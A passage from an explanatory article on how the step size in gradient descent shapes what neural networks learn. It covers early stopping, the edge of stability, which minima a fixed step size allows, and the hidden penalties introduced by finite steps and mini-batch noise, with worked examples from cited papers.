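| 1/k^(1/3) | 1 million | 1 | about 15,000 |

All four rows have the same guarantee, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The regulariser is the number of passes in the first and third rows, where the schedule is fixed in advance, and the step size in the other two, where training makes a single pass. In practice nobody knows β, but Lin and colleagues note that choosing the setting on held-out data achieves the same rate.

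The computational error limits how far larger steps can replace more passes. With a step size of 0.1, the step sizes would sum to 10,000 after a tenth of a pass, but the computational error would be 0.1, ten times the other two terms.

These are upper bounds, so equal bounds don't guarantee equal errors. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, including some on 1,000 examples from Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000. They used the hinge loss, which isn't smooth and for which their bound is weaker. With a constant step size of 1/√1000, the test error reached its minimum in fewer than 20 passes and then rose significantly. With steps of 1/(4√k), they saw no overfitting in 100 passes. The sums of the step sizes explain this difference. The decaying steps add up to about 158 over 100 passes, and the constant steps reach that total in five passes.

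They also varied the step size in single-pass runs. A step size of 1 overfitted, and 0.001 produced a function that was too smooth. This agrees with the theory, but it's weaker evidence that the sum of the step sizes matters, because larger steps also add more noise. When they tuned each method on held-out data, the single pass misclassified 16.6% of test examples, the multi-pass run with a constant step size 16.1%, and the multi-pass run with decaying steps 23.6%.

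### Steps near the stability limit

When the steps are large, the sum of the step sizes is no longer a good summary, because (1 − ηs)ᵗ in the exact share, 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵗ, is no longer close to e^(−sηt).

For the eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 used earlier, gradient descent diverges above a step size of 2. At 1.99, each step multiplies the error in the strongest direction by −0.99, so the weight jumps from one side of its best value to the other and settles very slowly. The factors for the other two directions are 0.80 and 0.98. After 100 steps, the remaining errors are 37%, almost nothing and 13%. Training normally learns the strongest pattern first, but here it learns it last. A run with a step size of 0.1 needs 1,990 steps to reach the same sum of step sizes, and it leaves almost no error in the first two directions and 14% in the third.

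Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, study how this affects runs that stop at the same training loss. Kernel methods are linear models on a fixed, often infinite, set of features, so the least-squares analysis applies. Suppose the errors in the three directions all start at 1 and training stops when the loss reaches 0.0005. With a step size of 0.1, almost all the remaining error is in the weakest direction, where it is 0.32. With a step size of 1.99, almost all of it is in the strongest direction, where it is only 0.03 because the loss is a hundred times more sensitive there. The squared distance to the best weights is therefore a hundred times smaller with the larger step size, at the same training loss.

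Their theorem generalises this example. Let κ_T be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the training loss, and κ_U the same ratio for the test error, which they also treat as quadratic. If the runs stop early enough that imperfect optimisation, rather than the limited data, causes most of the error, the test error with the large step size is at most 34 κ_U/κ_T times the test error with the small one.

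Whether this helps depends on how the test error weights the directions. In ordinary regression with plenty of data, it weights them much as the training loss does, so the two ratios are about equal and a factor of 34 doesn't guarantee any improvement. In classification, if a clear margin separates the classes, a function gets every label right once its weights are close enough to the ideal ones. The plain distance between its weights and the ideal ones is then what matters, and κ_U is 1.

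Beugnot and colleagues tested this on 1,000 handwritten digits, using features from a fixed convolutional network. Test accuracy rose as the step size approached the stability limit, but the advantage disappeared when they trained to a lower loss. The effect requires a carefully chosen step size. For eigenvalues between 0.01 and 1, the order reverses only for step sizes between 1.98 and 2, and one of their experiments used 99.999% of the limit. They don't recommend such steps for kernel regression, but their result shows that a larger step size can change which patterns an early-stopped model fits, even without mini-batch noise or changes in the features. The theorems of Wu and colleagues don't cover this case because they allow step sizes only up to half the stability limit.

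### Parts that learn at different speeds

A single stopping time can also be too late for one part of a model and too early for another. Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) use this in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* to explain epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again during training. Nakkiran and colleagues had linked this pattern to growing effective model complexity.

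Heckel and Yilmaz start with a linear model whose features are independent. Feature i has variance sᵢ, true weight wᵢ and its own step size ηᵢ. When examples far outnumber features, the expected error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is approximately the sum over features of

sᵢwᵢ² (1 − ηᵢsᵢ)²ᵗ + (σ²/n) [1 − (1 − ηᵢsᵢ)ᵗ]²

Each feature's error is the signal not yet fitted plus the noise already fitted, so it falls and then rises during training. The minimum comes early if ηᵢsᵢ is large and late if it is small. When features reach their minima at different times, the total error can dip twice.

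One of their examples has two features with variances 1 and 0.0225 and true weights 1.5 and 10. Each signal initially contributes 2.25 to the error, but with a common step size of 0.05, training fits the second about 46 times more slowly. To make the effect obvious, suppose the noise is so large that fitting it completely also adds 2.25 to the error for each feature. According to the formula, the total error then drops from 4.5 to 3.31 at step 14, climbs to 4.07 around step 80, falls to 3.38 around step 616, and finally rises towards 4.5.

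Raising the second feature's step size to 2.22 makes both features learn at the same speed. The two minima then coincide at step 14, the second dip disappears, and the lowest error is 2.25. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that, under the formula, lining up the minima this way always gives the lowest error that any choice of step sizes and stopping time can achieve. With a common step size, no stopping time brings the error below 3.31 in this example, because the sum of the step sizes is the same for both features and they need very different sums.

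They then tried the idea on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels randomised. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned faster than the convolutional layers. Giving it a smaller step size removed the double descent and lowered the best test error reached during training. In ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the double descent. They have no theory for these two networks.

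The intervention is good evidence that relative learning speeds matter. It doesn't fully rule out the complexity explanation, since slowing a layer also makes it fit the random labels later. But other experiments support the speed explanation. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) cites work by Stephenson and Lee, who avoided the second descent by removing the slow features or speeding them up. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) finds that a second linear layer adds further causes of double descent, including one that depends on how the inputs and outputs vary together.

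In the image experiments, the double descent seems to require label noise. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports that it disappeared when the labels were clean. With noisy labels, a new linear classifier trained on the network's internal features was more accurate on clean labels than the network itself. The network's last layer was therefore making poor use of those features, and a single stopping time for the whole network can't easily fix that.

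## Which solutions a fixed step size can settle on

The sum of the step sizes limits how far training can get, and the size of each step imposes a second limit that a longer run doesn't remove. In least squares this second limit hardly affects what the model learns, because a constant step size either works for the whole problem or makes training diverge. In a neural network, a step size that lets training settle on one solution can be too large for a sharper one.

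### The 2/η rule

The stability limit for a parabola also applies near a minimum w* of a neural network's training loss. If H is the Hessian at w*, the gradient nearby is approximately H(w − w*), so one step of gradient descent gives

wₜ₊₁ − w* ≈ (I − ηH)(wₜ − w*)

As in least squares, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s by 1 − ηs, so the distance grows if s exceeds 2/η. Gradient descent can therefore stay near a minimum only if the minimum's sharpness is at most 2/η, in which case the minimum is called a stable solution. A run from a random start has almost no chance of landing exactly on an unstable minimum, which is the only way it could stay there.

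An early version of the idea comes from Nar and Sastry (2018), in *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning*. One of their examples has a single variable:

L(x) = (x² + 1)(x − 1)²(x − 2)²

The loss is zero at both x = 1 and x = 2, but the curvature is 4 at x = 1 and 10 at x = 2. Gradient descent can settle at x = 1 with step sizes up to 0.5, but at x = 2 only with step sizes up to 0.2. If a run with a step size of 0.3 settles at a minimum, it almost certainly settles at x = 1. More steps or more random starts wouldn't change this.

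Nar and Sastry stress that the rule doesn't guarantee that training finds a stable solution, since it may keep bouncing around an unstable one. They fitted a network with 20 hidden units to 1,000 points on a curve. With a step size of 0.0002, training converged to a good fit. With 0.0003, it ended up switching between two different functions, one on odd steps and the other on even steps. (The step sizes are so small because their loss adds up the squared errors instead of averaging them.)

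### The edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* showed that full-batch training usually reaches the limit, so the rule matters in practice. One of the networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, which puts the sharpness limit at 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. The run would have diverged on a parabola, but here the loss started falling again, with brief rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

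The researchers call the initial rise in sharpness progressive sharpening. They found it, followed by the edge of stability, in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a Transformer trained on text. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness began rising at once and stopped near 300. Since only the step size had changed, it must have been limiting the sharpness.

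Keeping sharpness below the limit throughout training would often be impractical. When VGG, a standard convolutional network, was trained with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. A step size small enough to keep training stable throughout would need at least 16,622 steps, while training with a step size of 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5, took 329 steps.

Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide networks and on easy tasks. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, sharpness drops again near the end of training. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that with mini-batches, the full-batch sharpness stays below 2/η, while a different measure of curvature, taken on the mini-batches, hovers around 2/η. The 2021 work does not claim that sharpness is related to generalisation.

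### Why the sharpness hovers there

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training at the edge doesn't diverge. In a simplified picture, the loss is a valley, where x is the distance from the valley floor and S is the sharpness, or curvature across the valley. A point at distance x has an extra loss of ½Sx². If S varies along the valley, the gradient includes the term ½x²∇S, so gradient descent also pushes towards wider parts of the valley, where S is lower. Because x is squared, this push has the same direction on both sides of the valley, so it accumulates while the jumps from side to side cancel out.

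Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Their simplified equations are

xₜ₊₁ ≈ −(1 + ηyₜ) xₜ

yₜ₊₁ ≈ yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. While x is small, the sharpness increases by ηα per step. Once y is positive, the swings grow. When x² passes 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. When y turns negative, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again.

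Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent then stays close to the path of a constrained method, which takes ordinary gradient steps but returns to the set of weights with sharpness at most 2/η. In effect, the step size limits sharpness, although the loss contains no such constraint. The proof assumes progressive sharpening and allows only one unstable direction. Cohen and colleagues handle several by averaging over the oscillations. They find that, on average, training follows the gradient minus the part that would raise the largest eigenvalues above 2/η. Their derivation is informal, but its numerical predictions closely matched the long-run paths of practical networks. They also say that progressive sharpening still lacks a theoretical explanation.

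Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why training should head for 2/η from any starting point. If dₖ is the k-th step and rₖ is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the change in loss at each step has an exact formula. Adding these changes over K steps gives

Σ ‖dₖ‖² (2/η − rₖ) = 2(L₀ − L_K)

The loss can fall only so far, which caps the right-hand side. If the sum of the squared step lengths on the left grows without limit and the loss does not, the average of rₖ has to approach 2/η. This is a strong constraint on a run that keeps moving, but when a run converges smoothly, its squared steps have a finite total, and the curvature can stay far below 2/η. For example, on a parabola with a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.5, the equation holds even though 2/η is 4.

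The sharpness at which training settles also depends on the shape of the loss. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases*, study a family of losses with two weights. For those that change steeply away from their minima, gradient descent with large steps settles at a sharpness of at most about 1/η, half the stability limit of 2/η. Training therefore doesn't always hover near the limit, though it commonly does. The 2/η rule still holds in these cases because it only sets a maximum.

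### Two weights and one slope

A model with two weights shows what the limit does to the learned function. Let f(x) = abx, a line through the origin with slope ab. If the true slope is m and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − m)²

Every pair with ab = m is a minimum. The Hessian there has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve of minima, and the larger eigenvalue, a² + b², is the sharpness. Since (|a| − |b|)² can't be negative, the sharpness is at least 2|ab| = 2|m|. The flattest minima have |a| = |b|.

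A stable solution therefore exists only if 2|m| ≤ 2/η, or |m| ≤ 1/η. The steepest slope that training can settle on is 2 with a step size of 0.5 and 10 with a step size of 0.1. Doubling every input cuts this limit to a quarter, because it quadruples the curvature.

| a | b | Slope | Sharpness | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | 0.02 |
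| 1.73 | 1.73 | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 36.25 | 0.055 |

The weights in the first three rows all compute the same function, with a slope of 1. A step size of 0.5 makes the second and third sets unstable, but training can still learn the function by settling at the first. A step size can therefore rule out some weights without ruling out the function they compute. It excludes a function only if even the flattest set of weights for that function is too sharp, as with a slope of 3 at a step size of 0.5.

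The update rule also shows how training gets from sharp minima to flat ones. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − m)². With tiny steps this factor is almost 1, so the imbalance between the weights barely changes. Large steps shrink it whenever the error is large. Suppose m = 1 and training starts at a = 2.2 and b = 0. With tiny steps it ends near a = 2.24 and b = 0.45, where the sharpness is 5.24. With a step size of 0.5, training can't settle there, because the sharpness limit is 4. After a few large jumps it ends near a = 1.15 and b = 0.87, where the sharpness is 2.08. Both solutions have a slope of 1. Wang and colleagues study this effect, which they call balancing.

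If m is just above 1/η, training can end in a steady oscillation. With m = 2.25, a step size of 0.5 and two equal starting weights, the slope ends up alternating between about 1.41 and 2.84. Litman proves that in two-layer linear networks of any width, these oscillations begin as soon as the step size passes the limit.

Nar and Sastry extend the limit on the slope to linear networks with L layers. With a single weight per layer, the steepest stable slope is

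(2/(Lη))^(L/(2L−2))

At a step size of 0.1, this limit is 10 for two layers, about 4.1 for three and about 1.5 for ten, so the same step size restricts a deeper chain more. For wider layers, the formula limits the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the network can stretch an input. They also prove that in two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, the size of each training input x times the size of the network's output at x is at most 1/η. This limit applies when the loss is summed over the training examples. When the loss is averaged over n examples, as is usual, the limit becomes n/η, which rules out very little when n is large.

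### From sharpness to bending

How much a step size restricts functions depends on the model. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, point out that in deep linear networks, minima that compute different functions can be equally sharp. In the two-weight model, for example, the sharpness is 4.25 both for the weights 2 and 0.5, with a slope of 1, and for two equal weights with a slope of 2.125. They found a much more informative limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input:

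f(x) = c + Σᵢ vᵢ max(0, uᵢx + bᵢ)

The graph of such a function consists of straight pieces. Neuron i puts a bend at x = −bᵢ/uᵢ, where the slope changes by |vᵢuᵢ|. The total bending, ∫|f″(x)|dx, is the sum of the sizes of these slope changes. Multiplying uᵢ and bᵢ by ten and dividing vᵢ by ten leaves the function unchanged but can greatly change the sharpness, just as trading a against b does in the two-weight model.

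Mulayoff and colleagues therefore ask how flat the flattest weights for a given function can be. When the network fits every label exactly, the sharpness is at least the squared length of the gradient of its average prediction. The constant c contributes 1 to this squared length. Each neuron contributes at least twice its slope change, times a weight that depends on where the bend is. This follows from the inequality p² + q² ≥ 2pq, which also gave a² + b² ≥ 2|ab|. The sharpness of an interpolating solution is therefore at least 1 + 2∫|f″(x)|g(x)dx, where g is the weight. A stable solution has a sharpness of at most 2/η, so

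∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2

To define g, let X be a training input picked at random. For a neuron that is active to the right of its bend at x, the weight is

g⁺(x) = P(X > x)² · E[X − x | X > x] · √(1 + E[X | X > x]²)

The first factor is the square of the fraction of inputs to the right of x, and the second is their average distance from x. For a neuron active to the left of x, g⁻(x) is the mirror image. Since the flattest weights can use either kind of neuron, g(x) is the smaller of the two.

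Near the right-hand end of the data, few inputs lie beyond x and they are all close to it, so g⁺ goes to zero. A bend there changes only a few predictions, and only slightly, so it adds almost no curvature to the loss. A bend beyond the last input changes no training predictions, so the step size doesn't restrict it. The table shows the weight for many inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the largest slope change the bound allows if the function has only one bend.

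| Position of the bend | Weight g | Largest slope change at η = 0.4 | Largest slope change at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 31 | 1,500 |
| 0.25 | 0.0083 | 240 | 12,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.00055 | 3,600 | 180,000 |

Their experiments agree with the bound. In one, they trained a network until it was close to a minimum and then tripled the step size. The loss jumped, and training settled on a different function that also fitted the data but was smoother, especially in the middle. In another, a large step size produced a function that was flat in the middle of the data and bent strongly outside them.

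The proof requires that no bend fall exactly on a training input, because the loss has no Hessian there. This requirement is a problem at very large step sizes, because very smooth interpolating functions tend to bend at the data points. Mulayoff and colleagues also prove a version that allows bends at training inputs, but it has an extra term that is small only when the network has only a few more neurons than it needs.

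### Noisy labels

Interpolation is a poor goal when the labels are noisy. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement of an exact fit. Their Theorem 4.1 states that every stable solution satisfies

∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + x_max √(2L)

Here L is the remaining training loss, and x_max is the size of the largest input or 1, whichever is larger. The last term accounts for a second part of the Hessian, which comes from prediction errors and can offset some of the curvature that bends create. If the remaining errors are about as large as noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and x_max is 1, the term adds about 0.5.

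The theorem holds for any number of neurons and at any point in training where the sharpness is at most 2/η, even if that point isn't a minimum. This makes it more relevant to practice, since training at the edge of stability may never settle. It still requires that no bend fall exactly on a training input.

A function that fits noisy labels exactly has to bend a lot. Suppose n inputs are evenly spaced over a fixed interval. Neighbouring labels differ by roughly the noise level σ however close the inputs are, and the gap between inputs is proportional to 1/n, so the slopes between neighbours are of order σn. The function has to change slope by about that much at most of the n points, which makes the total bending of order σn². The weight g doesn't shrink with n in the middle of the data, so the weighted total also grows like σn². The bound allows this only if 1/η is at least of that order,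 so for a fixed noise level the step size η can be at most of order 1/n².

With 30 points between −0.5 and 0.5 and a noise level of 0.5, joining the points with straight lines gives a weighted bending of about 13. Under the bound, such a solution can be stable only at step sizes below about 0.07. With 300 points, the weighted bending is about 1,400, and the step size has to be below about 0.0007. Adding neurons doesn't raise these limits. They are much stricter than the random-label experiments on images would suggest, but they apply to networks with a single input and squared loss. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studies networks with many inputs, where stability protects far less well against overfitting.

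Qiao and colleagues tested the prediction on data of this kind. The true function was a tent that rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and falls back with slope −2. They took 30 evenly spaced points, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and trained a network of 100 neurons with full-batch gradient descent. The network learned a simple function with few bends when the step size was 0.4, and a much more irregular one that followed the noise when it was 0.01. A larger sum of step sizes could explain the more irregular fit only if the run with small steps had taken more than 40 times as many steps.

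The neurons had changed a good deal from their starting values, so the network was learning features and not just reweighting fixed ones. At large step sizes, training had moved most of the bends outside the range of the data, one of them beyond x = −800, where they no longer affect the shape of the fit between the points. The network still had 100 neurons, but many of them had become copies of one another on the training data.

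Qiao and colleagues varied the step size over a wider range and found that the error fell and then rose as the steps got larger. Small steps let the network fit the noise, while very large steps made the function too simple. Tuning the step size therefore had an effect similar to tuning an explicit penalty.

They attribute the rise at large step sizes to over-regularisation. If the true function bends much more than the bound allows, no stable solution can come close to it, and training can't bring the loss down to the noise level. The tent's slope changes by 4 at its peak, so its weighted bending is about 0.26. By the bound for exact fits, a step size above about 1.3 would exclude the tent even if the labels had no noise, although a flat line remains possible up to a step size of 2. With noisy labels the threshold is less definite, because the remaining loss loosens the bound.

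A single step size also has to work for the whole function. Suppose the true slope changes by 100 at the centre and is constant elsewhere. Keeping that bend requires a step size of at most about 0.14. At that step size, the bound allows about half the weighted bending needed to interpolate all 30 noisy points. The bound applies equally to real bends and bends that fit noise, so a step size small enough to keep the sharpest real feature may be too small to prevent fitting noise elsewhere.

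### More distance, smaller steps

Larger step sizes affect the complexity of the fit in two opposing ways. They increase the sum of step sizes over training, which allows more complex fits, as in the analysis of early stopping. But a larger individual step also limits training to settling on simpler fits, which is the effect described here.

The two-weight model shows both effects. Let the true slope be 3 and start with a = b = 0.1.

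| Step size | Steps | Sum of step sizes | Slope learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4.48 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 4.63 |

After 5 steps of size 0.1, training has barely started and just needs more steps. With a step size of 0.5, it covers the distance quickly but can't stay at a slope of 3, however many steps it takes. Cutting the step size to 0.1 at that point would let it settle.

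In real networks, the limit on individual step sizes takes effect only once training reaches it. Until then, many of the networks in the 2021 edge-of-stability experiments, though not all, followed the gradient-flow path. If the sharpness along that path never exceeds some value S_max and the step size stays below 2/S_max, only the sum of the step sizes affects the result. For the VGG network, 2/S_max was about 0.0009, far below the step size of 0.16 that trained it quickly.

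Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, mapped the change from one regime to the other. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 4,096, using ten optimisers and step sizes from about 10⁻⁷ to above 1. After they adjusted the step size for each optimiser's momentum, runs with small steps had almost the same loss and sharpness curves when plotted against the sum of the step sizes. At the lowest step sizes, the loss hardly fell during the run. In the middle range, larger steps gave a lower loss and a higher final sharpness, because training got further along the same path. At the highest step sizes, the final sharpness fell in inverse proportion to the step size.

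For a fixed number of steps, raising the step size can first make the final solution sharper and then flatter. It changes both the distance covered and the stability limit. If the larger step size gives a lower test error, the network may have learned more of the real pattern or kept less of the noise.

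## Finite steps and mini-batch noise as a hidden penalty

Even when a run stays well below the 2/η limit, each finite step lands slightly off the gradient-flow path. These errors are systematic, and to a first approximation they make training behave as if the loss contained an extra penalty whose strength is proportional to the step size.

### The loss that gradient descent follows

Numerical analysts study such errors with backward error analysis. They look for another smooth path that the steps follow more closely, rather than measuring how far the steps stray from the intended path. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) applied this method to full-batch gradient descent.

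With g again for the gradient at the current weights w and H for the Hessian, one step of gradient descent leads to w − ηg. Gradient flow over the same intrinsic time η curves as the gradient changes, and it reaches

w − ηg + (η²/2)Hg

up to terms in η³. To remove the difference, add a correction ηc to the velocity of the flow, so that dw/dτ = −g + ηc. Over an intrinsic time of η, the correction moves the weights by an extra η²c. This cancels the difference if c = −½Hg. Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖g‖², the corrected path is itself a gradient flow, on the loss

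L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

After one step of size η, gradient descent is about η³ away from the corrected flow and about η² away from ordinary gradient flow. On a parabola with curvature 1, for example, a step of size 0.1 multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.9. Gradient flow multiplies it by 0.9048 and the corrected flow by 0.9003.

The extra term penalises points where the loss is steep. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it leaves the global minima unchanged, and Barrett and Dherin point out that it can't help training escape from a local minimum. But it does change the path training takes, and when a whole curve of solutions fits the data, a different path can end at a different solution.

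In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, the penalty is (η/2)(a² + b²)L. At a minimum, a² + b² equals the sharpness, so the penalty favours flatter solutions while some error remains. The imbalance between the two weights shrinks at about the same rate along the corrected flow as under gradient descent. The effect is small at modest step sizes. In the earlier example that started at a = 2.2 and b = 0, training with a step size of 0.1 ends at a sharpness of 5.18, compared with 5.24 for tiny steps. The much flatter solution at a step size of 0.5 came from large jumps that the correction doesn't describe.

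The parabola shows why the correction fails for large steps. Once the curvature exceeds 1/η, each step lands on the far side of the minimum, and no gradient flow in one dimension can cross a minimum. Adding higher-order corrections doesn't help, because their sum stops converging at the same curvature, which is half the stability limit. The analysis therefore can't describe training at the edge of stability. Barrett and Dherin couldn't calculate the largest step size for which the analysis holds, but their experiments suggest that it covers much of the range in common use.

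A small experiment in the blog post *Implicit bias by large learning rate* suggests that the step sizes the analysis doesn't cover can matter most. A network with 100 hidden units had to learn the square of the first of its 30 inputs from 200 examples, using full-batch training. The test error was 0.40 at every step size up to 0.03. It fell at larger step sizes, but the network solved the task only at step sizes just below 0.096, where training began to diverge. The post attributes this to the penalty above. But a penalty proportional to the step size should have a gradual effect, so large oscillations probably contributed too.

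### The ratio of step size to batch size

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to mini-batches in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They split shuffled data into m batches and make one pass, taking one step per batch. Let g_k and H_k be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch k, and let g be the average of the g_k. To leading order, the pass moves the weights by −mηg, just as gradient flow would. The order of the batches makes no difference at this level, and the noise cancels because each example appears once.

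The order does matter at the next level. Earlier steps have moved the weights by the time batch j takes its turn, which changes its gradient. Each earlier batch k contributes η²H_j g_k to this change. Batch k comes before batch j in half of all possible orders, so the average contribution is

(η²/2) Σ_{j≠k} H_j g_k

Gradient flow on the full loss gives the same sum, except that it includes the pairs with j = k. Those pairs are missing here because a batch's gradient stays fixed during its own step. The missing part, (η²/2) Σ_k H_k g_k, is the gradient of (η²/4) Σ_k ‖g_k‖². Spread over the intrinsic time of the pass, mη, it gives the modified loss

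L(w) + (η/4m) Σ_k ‖∇L_k(w)‖²

where L_k is the loss on batch k. With a single batch, this is Barrett and Dherin's formula.

The average squared length of the batch gradients equals the squared length of the full gradient plus the spread of the batch gradients around it. Averaging over B examples divides that spread by about B when the dataset is much larger than a batch. The expected penalty is therefore approximately

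(η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4B) Γ

Here Γ is the average squared distance between the gradient on one example and the full gradient. With small batches, the second term usually dominates, so the strength of the penalty depends on η/B. Doubling both the step size and the batch size leaves it unchanged, which fits a rule of thumb engineers already used. With very large batches, the first term dominates and the batch size no longer matters.

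Unlike the full-batch penalty, the second term can be nonzero at a minimum of the loss. Suppose the two-weight model has reached the best slope for noisy data, with an error eᵢ left on example i. Γ is then (a² + b²) times the average of eᵢ²xᵢ², so mini-batch training still favours flatter weights after the loss has stopped falling. If the model fits every example exactly, Γ is zero and this effect disappears.

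Mini-batch noise doesn't always steer training toward particular functions. When a model fits a flat line at height w₀, the gradient on example i is w₀ − yᵢ, and these gradients have the same spread at every height. The noise makes the line jitter, but its penalty doesn't favour any height.

The derivation needs little more than gradient descent on a loss summed over examples, so *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) can apply it to networks that learn from linked data.

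### Adding the penalty by hand

If the hidden penalty explains why larger steps generalise better, adding it to the loss should bring the same benefit at a small step size. Smith and colleagues tested this by training a Wide-ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 passes with a batch size of 32 and a constant step size. With the ordinary loss, test accuracy was highest at a step size of 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016.

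They then cut the step size to 2⁻⁹ and added the mini-batch penalty explicitly, with a coefficient λ in place of η. Test accuracy was highest at λ = 2⁻⁶, the same value as the best step size from before. The penalty also removed most of the advantage of larger steps. The best step size for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy without the penalty, but both were 2⁻⁸ with it.

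The match is striking, partly because the derivation shouldn't be accurate at these step sizes. It assumes that the intrinsic time of one pass is small, but at a step size of 2⁻⁶ it is about 24, because a pass through 50,000 images takes about 1,560 steps. Smith and colleagues call the assumption extreme. They also averaged the best five of seven runs at each setting and used each run's highest test accuracy, which makes the results look somewhat better than a typical run.

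The match was looser for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The best λ was eight times the best step size, though a λ of twice the best step size did nearly as well.

Another of their experiments separates the penalty from the amount of noise by taking n small steps of size α on each batch before moving to the next. To leading order, this has the same effect and the same noise as one step of size nα. But the hidden penalty is proportional to α, because the gradient is recomputed at each step. On CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with 16, even though training with 16 steps made 16 times as many updates. The largest stable α was also smaller with 16 steps, which further weakened the penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy depended on α and hardly at all on nα. Both results favour the penalty as the explanation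 for better accuracy over the common view that the size of the random fluctuations helps.

### Noise in the labels

Some engineers deliberately add noise to the labels during training. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves a stronger result for this case. Every step adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to each label in the batch, so the gradient noise persists even when the network fits all the original labels.

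Consider a direction with curvature s near such a solution. Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηs and adds noise with variance ηλs, where

λ = ησ²/B

The displacement settles into a random jitter with variance λ/(2 − ηs). As at the edge of stability, a displacement x adds a term ½x²∇s to the gradient, which pushes the weights towards flatter parts of the valley. Here noise produces the displacement, so the push exists at any step size. Adding up the push over all directions gives the gradient of λR(w), with

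R(w) = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηsᵢ/2)

where the sᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small steps, R is about a quarter of the sum of the eigenvalues. As the sharpness approaches 2/η, R grows without limit. The table shows how much harder it pushes against an eigenvalue than the small-step formula would.

| Eigenvalue as a share of 2/η | Push relative to the small-step formula |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 |
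| 50% | 2 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99.5% | 200 |

A larger step size therefore strengthens the penalty by raising λ and by bringing the sharpest directions closer to the limit, where the penalty is steepest.

Damian and colleagues prove that training comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, a point where the gradient of that loss is nearly zero. They assume a smooth model, a start near a solution that fits the training data, and a sharpness that stays a fixed distance below the limit. For a constant step size, λR is a fixed penalty that describes training over the long run as well as over a few steps.

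The experiments started ResNet-18 from two solutions that fitted every CIFAR-10 training label but generalised badly. One came from full-batch training and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other came from first training the network on random labels and had a test accuracy of only 48%. Ordinary mini-batch training would stay at either solution, because the gradient on every example is zero there. With 20% of the labels randomly flipped during training, the network left both. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training from random weights when it started from the first solution, and came within one percentage point of that accuracy when it started from the second. Larger step sizes had a stronger effect.

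This kind of regularisation is slow. Once training reaches a curve of solutions along which the loss is flat, only the penalty moves the weights along it. Each step moves them by the step size η times a force proportional to η, so the total movement depends on the sum of the squared step sizes. *Implicit bias by large learning rate* notes that fitting the data takes roughly 1/η steps but minimising the penalty can take 1/η². In its example, a step size of 0.03 fitted the clean labels in 1,000 steps. With label noise, the same step size lowered the test error from 0.40 to 0.01, but took 100,000 steps.

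Schedules with the same sum of step sizes can therefore differ in how strongly they regularise. Cosine decay from η_max to zero has the same sum as a constant step size of η_max/2, but the sum of its squared step sizes is 1.5 times as large, and most of that sum comes early in the run.

### Training without mini-batch noise

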